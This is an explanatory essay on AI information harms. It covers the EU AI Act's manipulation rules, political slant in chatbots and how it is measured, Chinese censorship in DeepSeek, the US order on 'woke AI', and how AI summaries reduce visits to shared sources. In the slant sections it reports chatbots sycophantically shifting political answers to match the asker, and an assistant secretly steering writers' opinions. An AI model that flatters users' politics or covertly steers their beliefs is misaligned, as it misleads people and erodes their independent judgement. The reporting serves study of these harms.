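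The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that they must always assess. It describes this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. "Strategic" suggests that somebody has a plan, as in misuse. But the duties fall on the developer, even if someone else plans the manipulation, and the developer has to consider the risk before anyone has misused the model. Personalised targeting was one of the least effective methods in the British experiments.

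Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is binding law and applies to a wider group. It bans anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that works below people's awareness or uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

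The words "or the effect" matter most for the campaign and the shop, because neither can escape the ban merely by showing that it wanted votes or sales and never aimed to distort anyone's judgement. The recitals, which explain the Act, confirm that the significant harm need not be intended. They also state that ordinary, lawful advertising is not manipulation in itself, which protects a shop whose claims are true. Since the ban covers both supply and use, it can reach the company that sells a manipulative system as well as the deployer that runs it.

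A chatbot that poses as a trauma counsellor is plainly using a deceptive technique. It is harder to call a chatbot *purposefully* deceptive if it was instructed to present high-quality facts and got a third of them wrong, even if the effect on the listener is the same. A regulator might argue that a deployer that knew the error rate and left the chatbot running had adopted deception as its technique, and the deployer would answer that it had asked only for facts. On the regulator's argument, the deployer's test results would be the most important evidence, and a deployer that never ran tests would be harder to prosecute than one that did.

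## Political slant that was chosen and slant that was not

A chatbot can move people's political views even if nobody has tuned it to persuade them. Many models show slant, a consistent lean in their answers on contested questions. Sometimes a developer, a deployer or a government chose it. In other cases it emerges from training, and the developer finds out only when somebody measures it. A user who asks about immigration or Taiwan can't tell from the answer whether anyone chose the slant.

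### How slant gets into a model

Slant can enter at every stage of building a model. The first stage is training on bulk text, and a model trained on ten essays in favour of rent control for every one against will tend to favour it when continuing a sentence about rents. Developers decide which archives to use and which sites to filter out, and propagandists can plant their own text in the training data.

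Post-training adds the preferences of human raters, who compare answers and pick the better one. A rater may prefer the answer that sounds kinder or better informed without noticing that it is also closer to her own politics. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which can extend a slight preference among the raters to subjects they never rated. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that raters and training data often introduce bias unintentionally, but that people sometimes shape the output deliberately.

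The system prompt is added last, and a company can change it in minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains how the company uses both training and the system prompt to keep its chatbot even-handed. In training, it rewards answers that don't identify the model as conservative or liberal. The system prompt asks for balanced information and neutral terms. But businesses that build products on Claude don't have to keep these standards. Within Anthropic's usage policy, they can set it up to reflect their own values, including a slant that Anthropic tried to train away.

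Governments can restrict the training text, require a model to refuse certain questions, or decline to buy a model whose answers they dislike.

### Truthfulness data and a left lean

Raters reward answers for being helpful, harmless and true at once, so it was hard to know which goal produced a political slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to separate the goals by training reward models on truthfulness alone.

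To measure political lean, the researchers first had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair matched a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic, in similar style and length. A reward model leans left if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Three public reward models that other groups had trained on ordinary human preferences all leaned left.

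Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, training each size separately on each of four collections of true and false statements. The collections covered everyday facts, science questions, claims about people and places from Wikipedia, and questions designed to draw out false answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

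Political content in the data might have caused the lean, but the researchers had searched for such content, found it in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. Writing style was another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used the word "not" more often, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to text containing "not". To check, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, which language models had written, but not on the other three collections. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause.

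The lean also varied by topic, going left on climate, energy and labour unions and right on taxation. These were small models by today's standards, and a reward model is only one part of a chatbot. But the experiment makes it plausible that a developer who aims only for accuracy can end up with a model that has a political lean.

### What counts as neutral

To correct a lean, a developer has to decide what a neutral answer would look like, and the people who measure slant don't agree on that. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall left the decision to readers, asking more than 10,000 people in the US to judge the slant of answers from 24 models, made by eight companies, to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly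 all the answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, came second. The perceived slant of models from Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

In one answer that readers saw as left-leaning, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and trusted them more. Hall concedes that an answer people perceive as neutral may not be correct.

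Developers have preferred to write their own definitions of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a legitimate dispute, and refusing a political question without a valid reason. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles each, and had a version of GPT-5 grade the answers from 0 (unbiased) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

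OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. Because most people ask ChatGPT about other things, the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's test compares a model's responses to 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, such as one for and one against a party's healthcare policy. A model scores well if it gives both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 from xAI 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude graded the responses, and Anthropic found broadly similar results with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed on some pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias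 in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response looked helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. Anthropic also tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, though it had found that system prompts can appreciably change the result.

xAI's models therefore look slanted on one measure and fair on another. The two studies tested different models, which may be the whole explanation. But a model can also write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean when somebody asks it an open question.

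Academic work in 2026 has mostly cast doubt on single scores for political slant. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on two scales, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. It sampled 300 variations in features such as wording, answer format and the order of options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the result considerably. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found closed models markedly more progressive than open ones on cultural questions, and argues that a single axis can't describe a model's politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson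 Nosti, 2026) has models predict votes and compares the predictions with how parties actually voted, so the reference point comes from parliaments rather than from whoever wrote a questionnaire.

| Who measured | What counts as neutral | How a slanted model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Readers from both parties see no lean | It leaves out a fact that neither party likes |
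| OpenAI | Answers avoid five listed faults | The grading model has the same lean |
| Anthropic | Opposite requests get equally good help | It leans when the user's question takes no side |
| Chatterjee | The middle of the Political Compass | Some wordings of the test pull it to the middle |

Critics doubt that any definition could settle the matter. Fisher and colleagues argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since moderate views are a position too. Saying nothing tends to favour whoever is already stronger. Even a bare fact can look like an endorsement, as when a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies with the current share. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Anthropic's test is closest to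 neutrality of procedure because it checks whether both sides get the same treatment, while readers' ratings are closer to neutrality of effect.

### Answers that change with the person asking

All these tests assume that a model has a position to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six leading models and varied only what the asker said about herself. Many of the questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much of one set of answers would have to shift, and how far, to match the other.

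On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. Adding a sentence in which the asker called herself a conservative Republican lowered that figure to between 14% and 43%, and adding one in which she called herself a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%. On the distance measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

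Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a model given no information about the asker treats her as an academic who expects left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, though nobody had mentioned politics. The models mostly described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. However, a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer. Part of the imbalance is also probably because a model that already leans left has little room to move further left.

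If this is right, part of the lean is the same sycophancy that led OpenAI to roll back a model update in April 2025. A conservative who mentions her politics may never see the left-leaning answers reported in headlines. The chatbot agrees with her instead, which makes it harder for her to test her own views, whatever its average political score.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Slant matters only if it affects people. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

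Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help and accepted only 11.5% whole from its suggestions. Yet people with the assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who took longer over their posts.

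Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant produced a similar shift the other way. Both effects were small by convention, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Most people did not notice the bias. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% thought so, more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

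Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to see what was possible, and a lean that emerges from training would usually be weaker. They asked participants for their views only minutes later, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. They also picked a subject on which few people have fixed views, so it can't show whether the same method would work on a subject like abortion. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, repeated the result in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were again unaware of the bias. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers still need to study such effects under realistic conditions.

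This assistant made one set of opinions easier to type without arguing with anyone, unlike the chatbots that campaigns might tune to persuade. The participants didn't know about the researchers' instructions and responded only to the words on the screen, so an assistant that had picked up the same slant from its training text would presumably have had the same effect.

### Refusals and official positions in Chinese models

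Chinese developers choose some slants because the law requires them. Under China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the public must uphold "core socialist values". The rules also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or that damages national unity.

The results became visible abroad when DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in January 2025. Users found that it declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China. In the company's app, an answer sometimes appeared and then vanished, which suggests a filter separate from the model. People who ran R1 on other computers avoided the filter but still got refusals and official phrases, because these also came from the model's training. DeepSeek had published the weights, so the American company Perplexity could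 retrain the model to answer such questions, and it released its version within weeks.

Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but not when it states an official position in the same confident tone it uses for a recipe. The usual tests of slant can miss both because of the subjects they cover. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, and DeepSeek's answers on those looked close to neutral to American readers.

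Slant can also be one person's choice rather than the company's. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation.

### Putting the three questions to slant

The classification of DeepSeek's slant depends on whether one looks at the state or the company. A government that forbids discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown wants people not to learn about it, so the information harm is its purpose, which is the highest level of fault. DeepSeek's engineers may want only to keep their product legal. In that case, users' ignorance is a side effect that they know about and have a strong reason to accept.

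DeepSeek's system behaves as the company intended, so the case falls into the gap in Shah and colleagues' scheme and isn't misuse under their definition. Anderljung and Hazell's definition fits better, but it requires a harmful outcome, and Beijing would say that its censorship rules protect social stability. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, someone who thinks censorship is unethical can call this misuse without showing that DeepSeek meant to harm anyone.

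The single-actor test also gives two results, depending on the actor. If DeepSeek alone had refused to comply with China's rules, it would have risked losing the right to offer its service there, and its competitors' models would still have refused the same questions. But the Chinese state could remove most of the harm by changing those rules.

A political lean that nobody chose seems to be an accident until the company measures it and releases the model anyway, which makes it a known side effect. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", so it didn't intend biased answers. How much blame a company deserves for a known lean depends on what it does next. OpenAI reports a 30% reduction in bias and promises more work, which is different from ignoring the result. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it was in 2023, when researchers had only begun to publish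 on the subject. A partial fix is easy, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall got more neutral answers by changing the instructions.

Correcting a political lean is also a political decision, because someone has to choose the target. A company that has measured its model's lean can keep it, or move the model towards the centre of American opinion or towards whatever its owner considers the centre. Each of these options is a policy, so in that sense a slant becomes chosen once the developer has measured it.

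The unchosen lean could also be called structural. Models from companies with very different owners lean the same way, which suggests a common cause. Developers draw on overlapping archives of web text, and those who train on public collections of human preferences learn from the same raters. If one company replaced its raters, its rivals' models would still lean as before. But the sizes of the leans differ much more than their directions. Google's models had a quarter of the perceived slant of OpenAI's, and Llama 4 scored far below four other companies' models for even-handedness. Shared text and raters may explain why models lean left, but they don't explain why a particular company left its model leaning so far.

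### When a lean may be accurate

Some people would reject this whole classification because they think part of the lean is accuracy. If the evidence favours one party's position, a truthful model will sound partisan to the other party. The experiment with truthfulness data is compatible with that view, especially on climate change, where a political dispute overlaps with a scientific finding. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on balance may have to let in misinformation. Correcting the lean would then cause the information harm, because a reader who comes to see a well-supported finding as one of two equal opinions knows less than before.

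This argument works for factual questions but not for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what matters. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose topics like this. Democrats also saw a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies, so the complaint doesn't come only from Republicans who dislike the facts. Fulay and colleagues don't claim that left-leaning statements are truer, and their models preferred the right-leaning ones on tax.

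The flip that Törnberg and Schimmel found is even harder to reconcile with the defence that a lean is accurate. If a model leaned left because the evidence did, it should give conservatives and progressives the same answer. A developer defending a lean as accurate therefore has to do so question by question, and show that the answer stays the same whoever asks. Hall accepts that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh readers' perceptions, and calls neutrality "not a panacea".

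### The US order on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of the agendas it is meant to keep out, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had described DEI as the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

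On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance repeats the order's rule that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, with an exception for judgments that the user prompted or can readily see. In Rawls's terms, this is mainly neutrality of aim. The rule covers an owner who secretly trains a chatbot to share his politics, but it allows the same slant if he discloses it.

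The word "intentionally" makes the rule hard to apply to a lean that came from shared training text. Nobody intended such a lean, at least until the developer measured it, and the rule doesn't settle whether leaving a known lean in place counts as encoding it. Fisher and colleagues add that outsiders can never fully establish what a decision-maker intended. The order's other principle, which requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, might cover some of these leans, but not one on the death penalty.

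According to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, the guidance requires vendors to supply at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, system or data, resources for users and a way for users to give feedback. For some uses, agencies may also ask about training, evaluations and changes by third parties. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. MeriTalk reports that they should also amend existing contracts where practicable and must give employees a way to report systems that do not comply. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to follow the guidance for them too. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on including the two principles in its new solicitations and orders.

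The vendor, which may not be the developer, carries most of the risk because it can lose the contract. A contractor that sells an agency an assistant running on another company's model has to answer for a slant that it didn't create and perhaps can't inspect. The order places no duties on raters, publishers of training text or rival developers, so it doesn't address any structural cause.

Enforcement depends heavily on what vendors report about themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing self-evaluation and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. There is no agreed test, so a vendor could choose one that suits its model. For example, GPT-5 looks nearly objective on OpenAI's measure but trails four competing models on Anthropic's.

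The order also gives the government some influence over what models say. Free Systems' essay *AI's Political Architecture*, in which Hall discusses his research, said that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. The order is far narrower than China's rules, because a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. Companies that do may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, though, and the public would then get the model that the agencies approved. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". An official who mistook an accurate answer for an ideological one could press a vendor to change it, and the vendor would have good reason to agree if a contract were at stake.

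## Harm that comes from millions of ordinary uses

Unlike propaganda, wrong answers and slant, some information harms leave behind no faulty text that a critic can point to. A novelist gets a good plot from a chatbot. A programmer gets his code working without posting a question on a forum. Someone with a sore knee reads the summary above her search results and doesn't visit the sites it draws on. All of them are better off, but if enough people do the same, stories may become more alike, the forum may stop collecting answers, and the sites may lose the readers who kept them going.

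Harms from millions of ordinary uses are the strongest candidates for structural risk, provided that no single actor could prevent most of the damage. They don't look like misuse because nobody intends them, and they don't look like accidents because the systems do what their developers want.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Much of this debate stems from an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, published as *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* in *Science Advances* in 2024. Some people wrote stories with access to plot ideas from a language model, and others wrote without them. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of people who build software by describing it to an AI, summarizes the results. The ideas made individual stories more novel and more useful, the usual tests of creativity, and helped the least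 creative writers most. But the stories written with AI help also resembled each other more, because writers stayed close to the model's ideas.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose 100 writers each have their own plot, many of them dull, and the model tends to suggest the same five good ones. Every writer who swaps a dull plot for a suggestion improves her story. If they all take suggestions, only five plots remain, and no writer notices because none sees what the others accepted.

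Later research has mostly found the same pattern, though not everywhere. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that people working with AI produce more homogeneous output "in some settings". Creativity gains varied widely between studies, and only the choice of model consistently explained the larger gains. *One Tool, One Taste?* describes a crowdsourcing challenge in which people working alone came up with more novel solutions, while AI-assisted solutions scored higher on feasibility and value.

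The harm also depends on whether phrasing or content becomes more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which examines 44 years of papers from a computing conference, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that language models kept the core content the same but made the texts more uniform and less complex. A 2026 paper by Burtch has a similar message in its subtitle, "AI Homogenizes Syntax, Not (Necessarily) Semantics". If only the phrasing converges, readers lose variety but not much knowledge. Content is more likely to converge when people ask an AI for ideas, as Doshi and Hauser's writers did for their plots, than when they ask it to tidy their sentences.

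Some of the measured similarity may also result from how researchers measure it. They usually have a model turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how close the lists are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual score depends first on text length. If people write longer texts with AI than without it, some of the apparent convergence could be a difference in length. Earlier studies were also narrow, covering only a few fixed combinations of AI tools, tasks and users, according to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026).

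None of this work measured whether a group with more similar ideas ends up knowing less. That inference relies on older research, such as Scott Page's work on problem-solving, which found that a group's diversity can matter more than its members' individual ability, especially on complex problems. As a counterexample, the review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, but their opening moves became less varied. Some of the lost variety may come from learning, since players who find out that an opening is bad will stop using it. Sameness harms knowledge when people converge on something false, or when a good alternative disappears because nobody suggests it.

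### Fewer questions, visits and clicks

The effect on shared sources is easier to count. Programmers ask and answer questions publicly on Stack Overflow, and the answers stay there for anyone with the same problem. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared activity on the site after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with activity on Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Kallel's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) puts the decline in public knowledge sharing at 25%.

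The comparison rules out causes that affected all such sites alike, but not problems specific to Stack Overflow, such as impatience with its moderators. The missing questions might also have been ones the site had already answered many times, but the researchers found that both experienced users and beginners were posting less. They counted posts rather than measuring what people learned, and a programmer who asked ChatGPT may know just as much as he would have learned from the forum. The loss falls on people who would have found the discussion later, and nobody has measured how much less they know.

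Wikipedia's readership is harder to interpret. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported that human page views were down roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. The foundation had just revised its bot detection after a surge of apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil, so the figure is reliable only if the new method catches bots equally well in both years. The foundation's spokesman Marshall Miller, quoted by FlowingData, blamed both generative AI and social media but did not say how much each contributed.

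The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. According to Wikimedia Movement Insights, the foundation's data team, page views across all its projects were 18.1 billion a month in the year to June 2023, 19.4 billion a year later and 18.0 billion the year after that. The fall brought readership back to about its 2023 level. Newer figures won't settle the question soon, because Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) records that probable bots have been inflating the count of human visitors.

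Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, try to isolate the effect of Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries shown above the ordinary search results. American users got them by default in May 2024, but users in the European Union did not until early 2025. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions, and did the same for about 530,000 articles with French versions. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so a drop in only the English figures after May 2024 would point to the summaries as the cause.

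Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan model the expected number of visits as exp(*a* + *d* + *β*), where *a* is an article's usual popularity in its language, *d* is the effect of the month, and *β* applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. The German comparison gives *β* = −0.0561. Since exp(−0.0561) is about 0.945, English articles lost about 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German ones. The loss relative to the French ones was 4.82%. The researchers estimate that this amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month.

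The true effect of seeing a summary is probably larger, since most readers of English Wikipedia were outside the United States and many searches produced no summary. But the estimate assumes that the English and German figures would otherwise have kept moving together. It would still hold under modest departures from that assumption, up to 40% of the largest gap that had opened before the launch. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, which the researchers treat only as evidence of the effect's direction.

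Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary 1% of the time. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, and people who ask simple questions may be less likely to click anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and found that the gap remained after controlling for the form of the query and each person's habits. They do not claim that the summaries caused it.

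A randomised experiment settles most of that doubt. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension silently removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it. That is a fall of 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike. The participants were active desktop users, so the effect may differ in size for people on phones.

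Summaries also appeared on about 42% of searches in this experiment, compared with 18% in Pew's data from ten months earlier. The samples differ, but if summaries have spread that much, the older studies understate the current loss.

### From lost visits to lost knowledge

The woman with the sore knee may have learned what she needed from the summary without clicking a link. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say they did not estimate whether publishers or volunteers now produce less. They cite earlier research suggesting that Wikipedia's contributors write more when more people read their work. Another study they cite found that, after ChatGPT's launch, readership fell most for articles that resembled ChatGPT's output, but its evidence that editing fell was weaker. A study of Reddit, a major source for the summaries, found that commenting rose after AI Overviews arrived.

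Experience with news aggregators is also a reason not to assume the worst. When Google News stopped operating in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell, which suggests that the service had been sending them readers. But an aggregator shows a headline and a link, while an AI summary can give readers what they want without a visit to the source. The harm would come later, if a local newspaper closed or a volunteer stopped updating an article and nobody replaced them.

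Several formal models describe how such a decline could reinforce itself. The best known is a 2026 model of "knowledge collapse" by the economist Daron Acemoglu with Kong and Ozdaglar, which Kallel summarises. It distinguishes general knowledge, which accumulates slowly and is shared by everyone, from knowledge of a particular situation. A farmer, for example, needs to know how a crop disease spreads and also whether it has reached her own field. Each kind of knowledge is worth more when the other is good.

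A farmer who inspects her field learns about her own crop and adds a little to general knowledge, perhaps by telling her neighbours. She decides how often to inspect based on her own benefit, ignoring the benefit to others. If an AI system tells her about her field directly, she has less reason to inspect, and her contribution to general knowledge stops. If enough people respond this way, general knowledge shrinks. Because general knowledge and knowledge of particular fields are complementary, decisions about particular fields get worse too. General knowledge can then settle at a low level.

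A more accurate AI can leave people worse off. Improvements help at first, but past some point they lead so many people to stop learning that the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice.

The argument depends on how much people cut their effort. If farmers keep inspecting their fields out of habit or curiosity, there is no collapse. Kallel treats Stack Overflow's decline as partial evidence that people do cut back, but argues that better ways of collecting verified human knowledge could prevent a catastrophe. For instance, the farmer's AI could publish what it finds in her field, which would replace the contribution she no longer makes.

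Other models also reach mixed results. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Baumann and colleagues found that welfare can fall below its level before AI, while Collins and colleagues found that people can escape the trap if they go back to learning for themselves whenever copying the AI fails. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models human skill, AI skill, demand for AI answers, and the size and quality of the shared archive. The result can be healthy growth, stagnation or collapse. Collapse is therefore possible under the models' stated assumptions, but nobody has yet shown which assumptions describe the real world.

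### A thousand users and one redesign

Suppose 1,000 people can each gain 1 unit of benefit by asking a chatbot a question, but each use takes 0.003 units from everyone because it slightly worsens the sources they share. If everyone asks once, each person gains 1 and loses 1,000 × 0.003 = 3, ending at −2. Without the chatbot, everyone would be at 0.

Each use brings its user a gain of 1 and imposes a total cost of 3, so it does more harm than good, but the cost is spread so thinly, at 0.003 per person, that no victim would notice it. A user who stops alone gives up her gain of 1 and saves herself only 0.003, which leaves her at −2.997 instead of −2. At least 334 people would have to agree to stop before those who kept the agreement came out ahead, since 334 × 0.003 is just over 1.

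So far this is a typical structural harm, but a chatbot's supplier can change the product for all its users at once. Suppose a redesign cuts the harm from each use from 0.003 to 0.001, for example by sending readers to the original sources.

| Who adopts the redesign | Loss per person | Where each person ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | −2 |
| One of ten equal suppliers (100 users) | 2.8 | −1.8 |
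| A supplier with 900 users | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Every supplier | 1 | 0 |

The supplier with 900 users can remove 60% of the harm by itself, so that case passes the single-actor test. One of ten equal suppliers can remove less than 7%, so that case fails, even though the users' behavior and the initial harm are the same in both. In general, if a supplier's share of use is *s* and its redesign removes a fraction *r* of the harm from its own users' activity, it can prevent *r* × *s* of the total harm. Here *r* is two-thirds, so a supplier needs more than 75% of the market to prevent more than half of the harm.

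Even a monopolist would fail the test if the best available redesign removed less than half of the harm. A large supplier could also fail if the redesign drove users away. If 300 of its 900 users moved to rivals that had changed nothing, the loss per person would be 1.8, and the supplier would have prevented only 40% of the original harm. This is the strongest version of the claim that competition limits what a company can do, and whether it holds depends on how much users dislike the redesign.

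The toy example assumes that each use does the same harm whoever supplies it, which is a poor assumption when the harm is sameness. A supplier that serves nearly everyone can offer more varied suggestions, for instance through several AI characters with different outlooks, which is the approach of *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025). If ten suppliers have different models, the differences between them may provide some of that variety without anybody planning it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes this case in its title.

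But having several suppliers helps only if their models differ. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people's writing converges even when they use models from different companies. Ten suppliers may then narrow the range of writing almost as much as one would, and none of them could fix it alone. This convergence therefore fits the structural category better than the loss of traffic from search does.

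### Google's summaries under the single-actor test

Google looks much more like the supplier with 900 users. Google says more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month (Thubron, *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out*), and it has about 90% of the global search market. At that share, a redesign would have to restore about 56% of the clicks lost in Google's own results to prevent most of the harm from summaries in search. Removing the summaries would do that. A milder change might too, because Agarwal and Sen found that the loss was concentrated where the summary appeared at the top of the page.

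Their experiment also weakens the claim that competition forces Google to show summaries. People whose summaries had disappeared searched as often as before and were just as satisfied with the results. However, they generally didn't realise what the extension was doing, and two weeks is a short time to switch search engines. A satisfaction survey may also miss a few seconds saved on each search.

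Google says the summaries help people discover sources and that the clicks they do produce are higher quality. In the experiment, visitors who clicked through did not stay longer on the publisher's page when a summary had been present. Google may sincerely have expected otherwise in 2024. Now that there is a randomised result, the lost traffic is closer to a known side effect, although its effect on knowledge is still uncertain.

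Google can prevent most of the damage from its own summaries, but perhaps not most of the damage from AI answers in general, because someone who asks ChatGPT never sees Google's results page. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another site between October 2024 and July 2025, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. A session can contain several messages, so the gap per question is probably wider. If people are moving from search engines to assistants, publishers would still lose readers even if Google restored every link on its own pages.

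### The EU and UK proceedings

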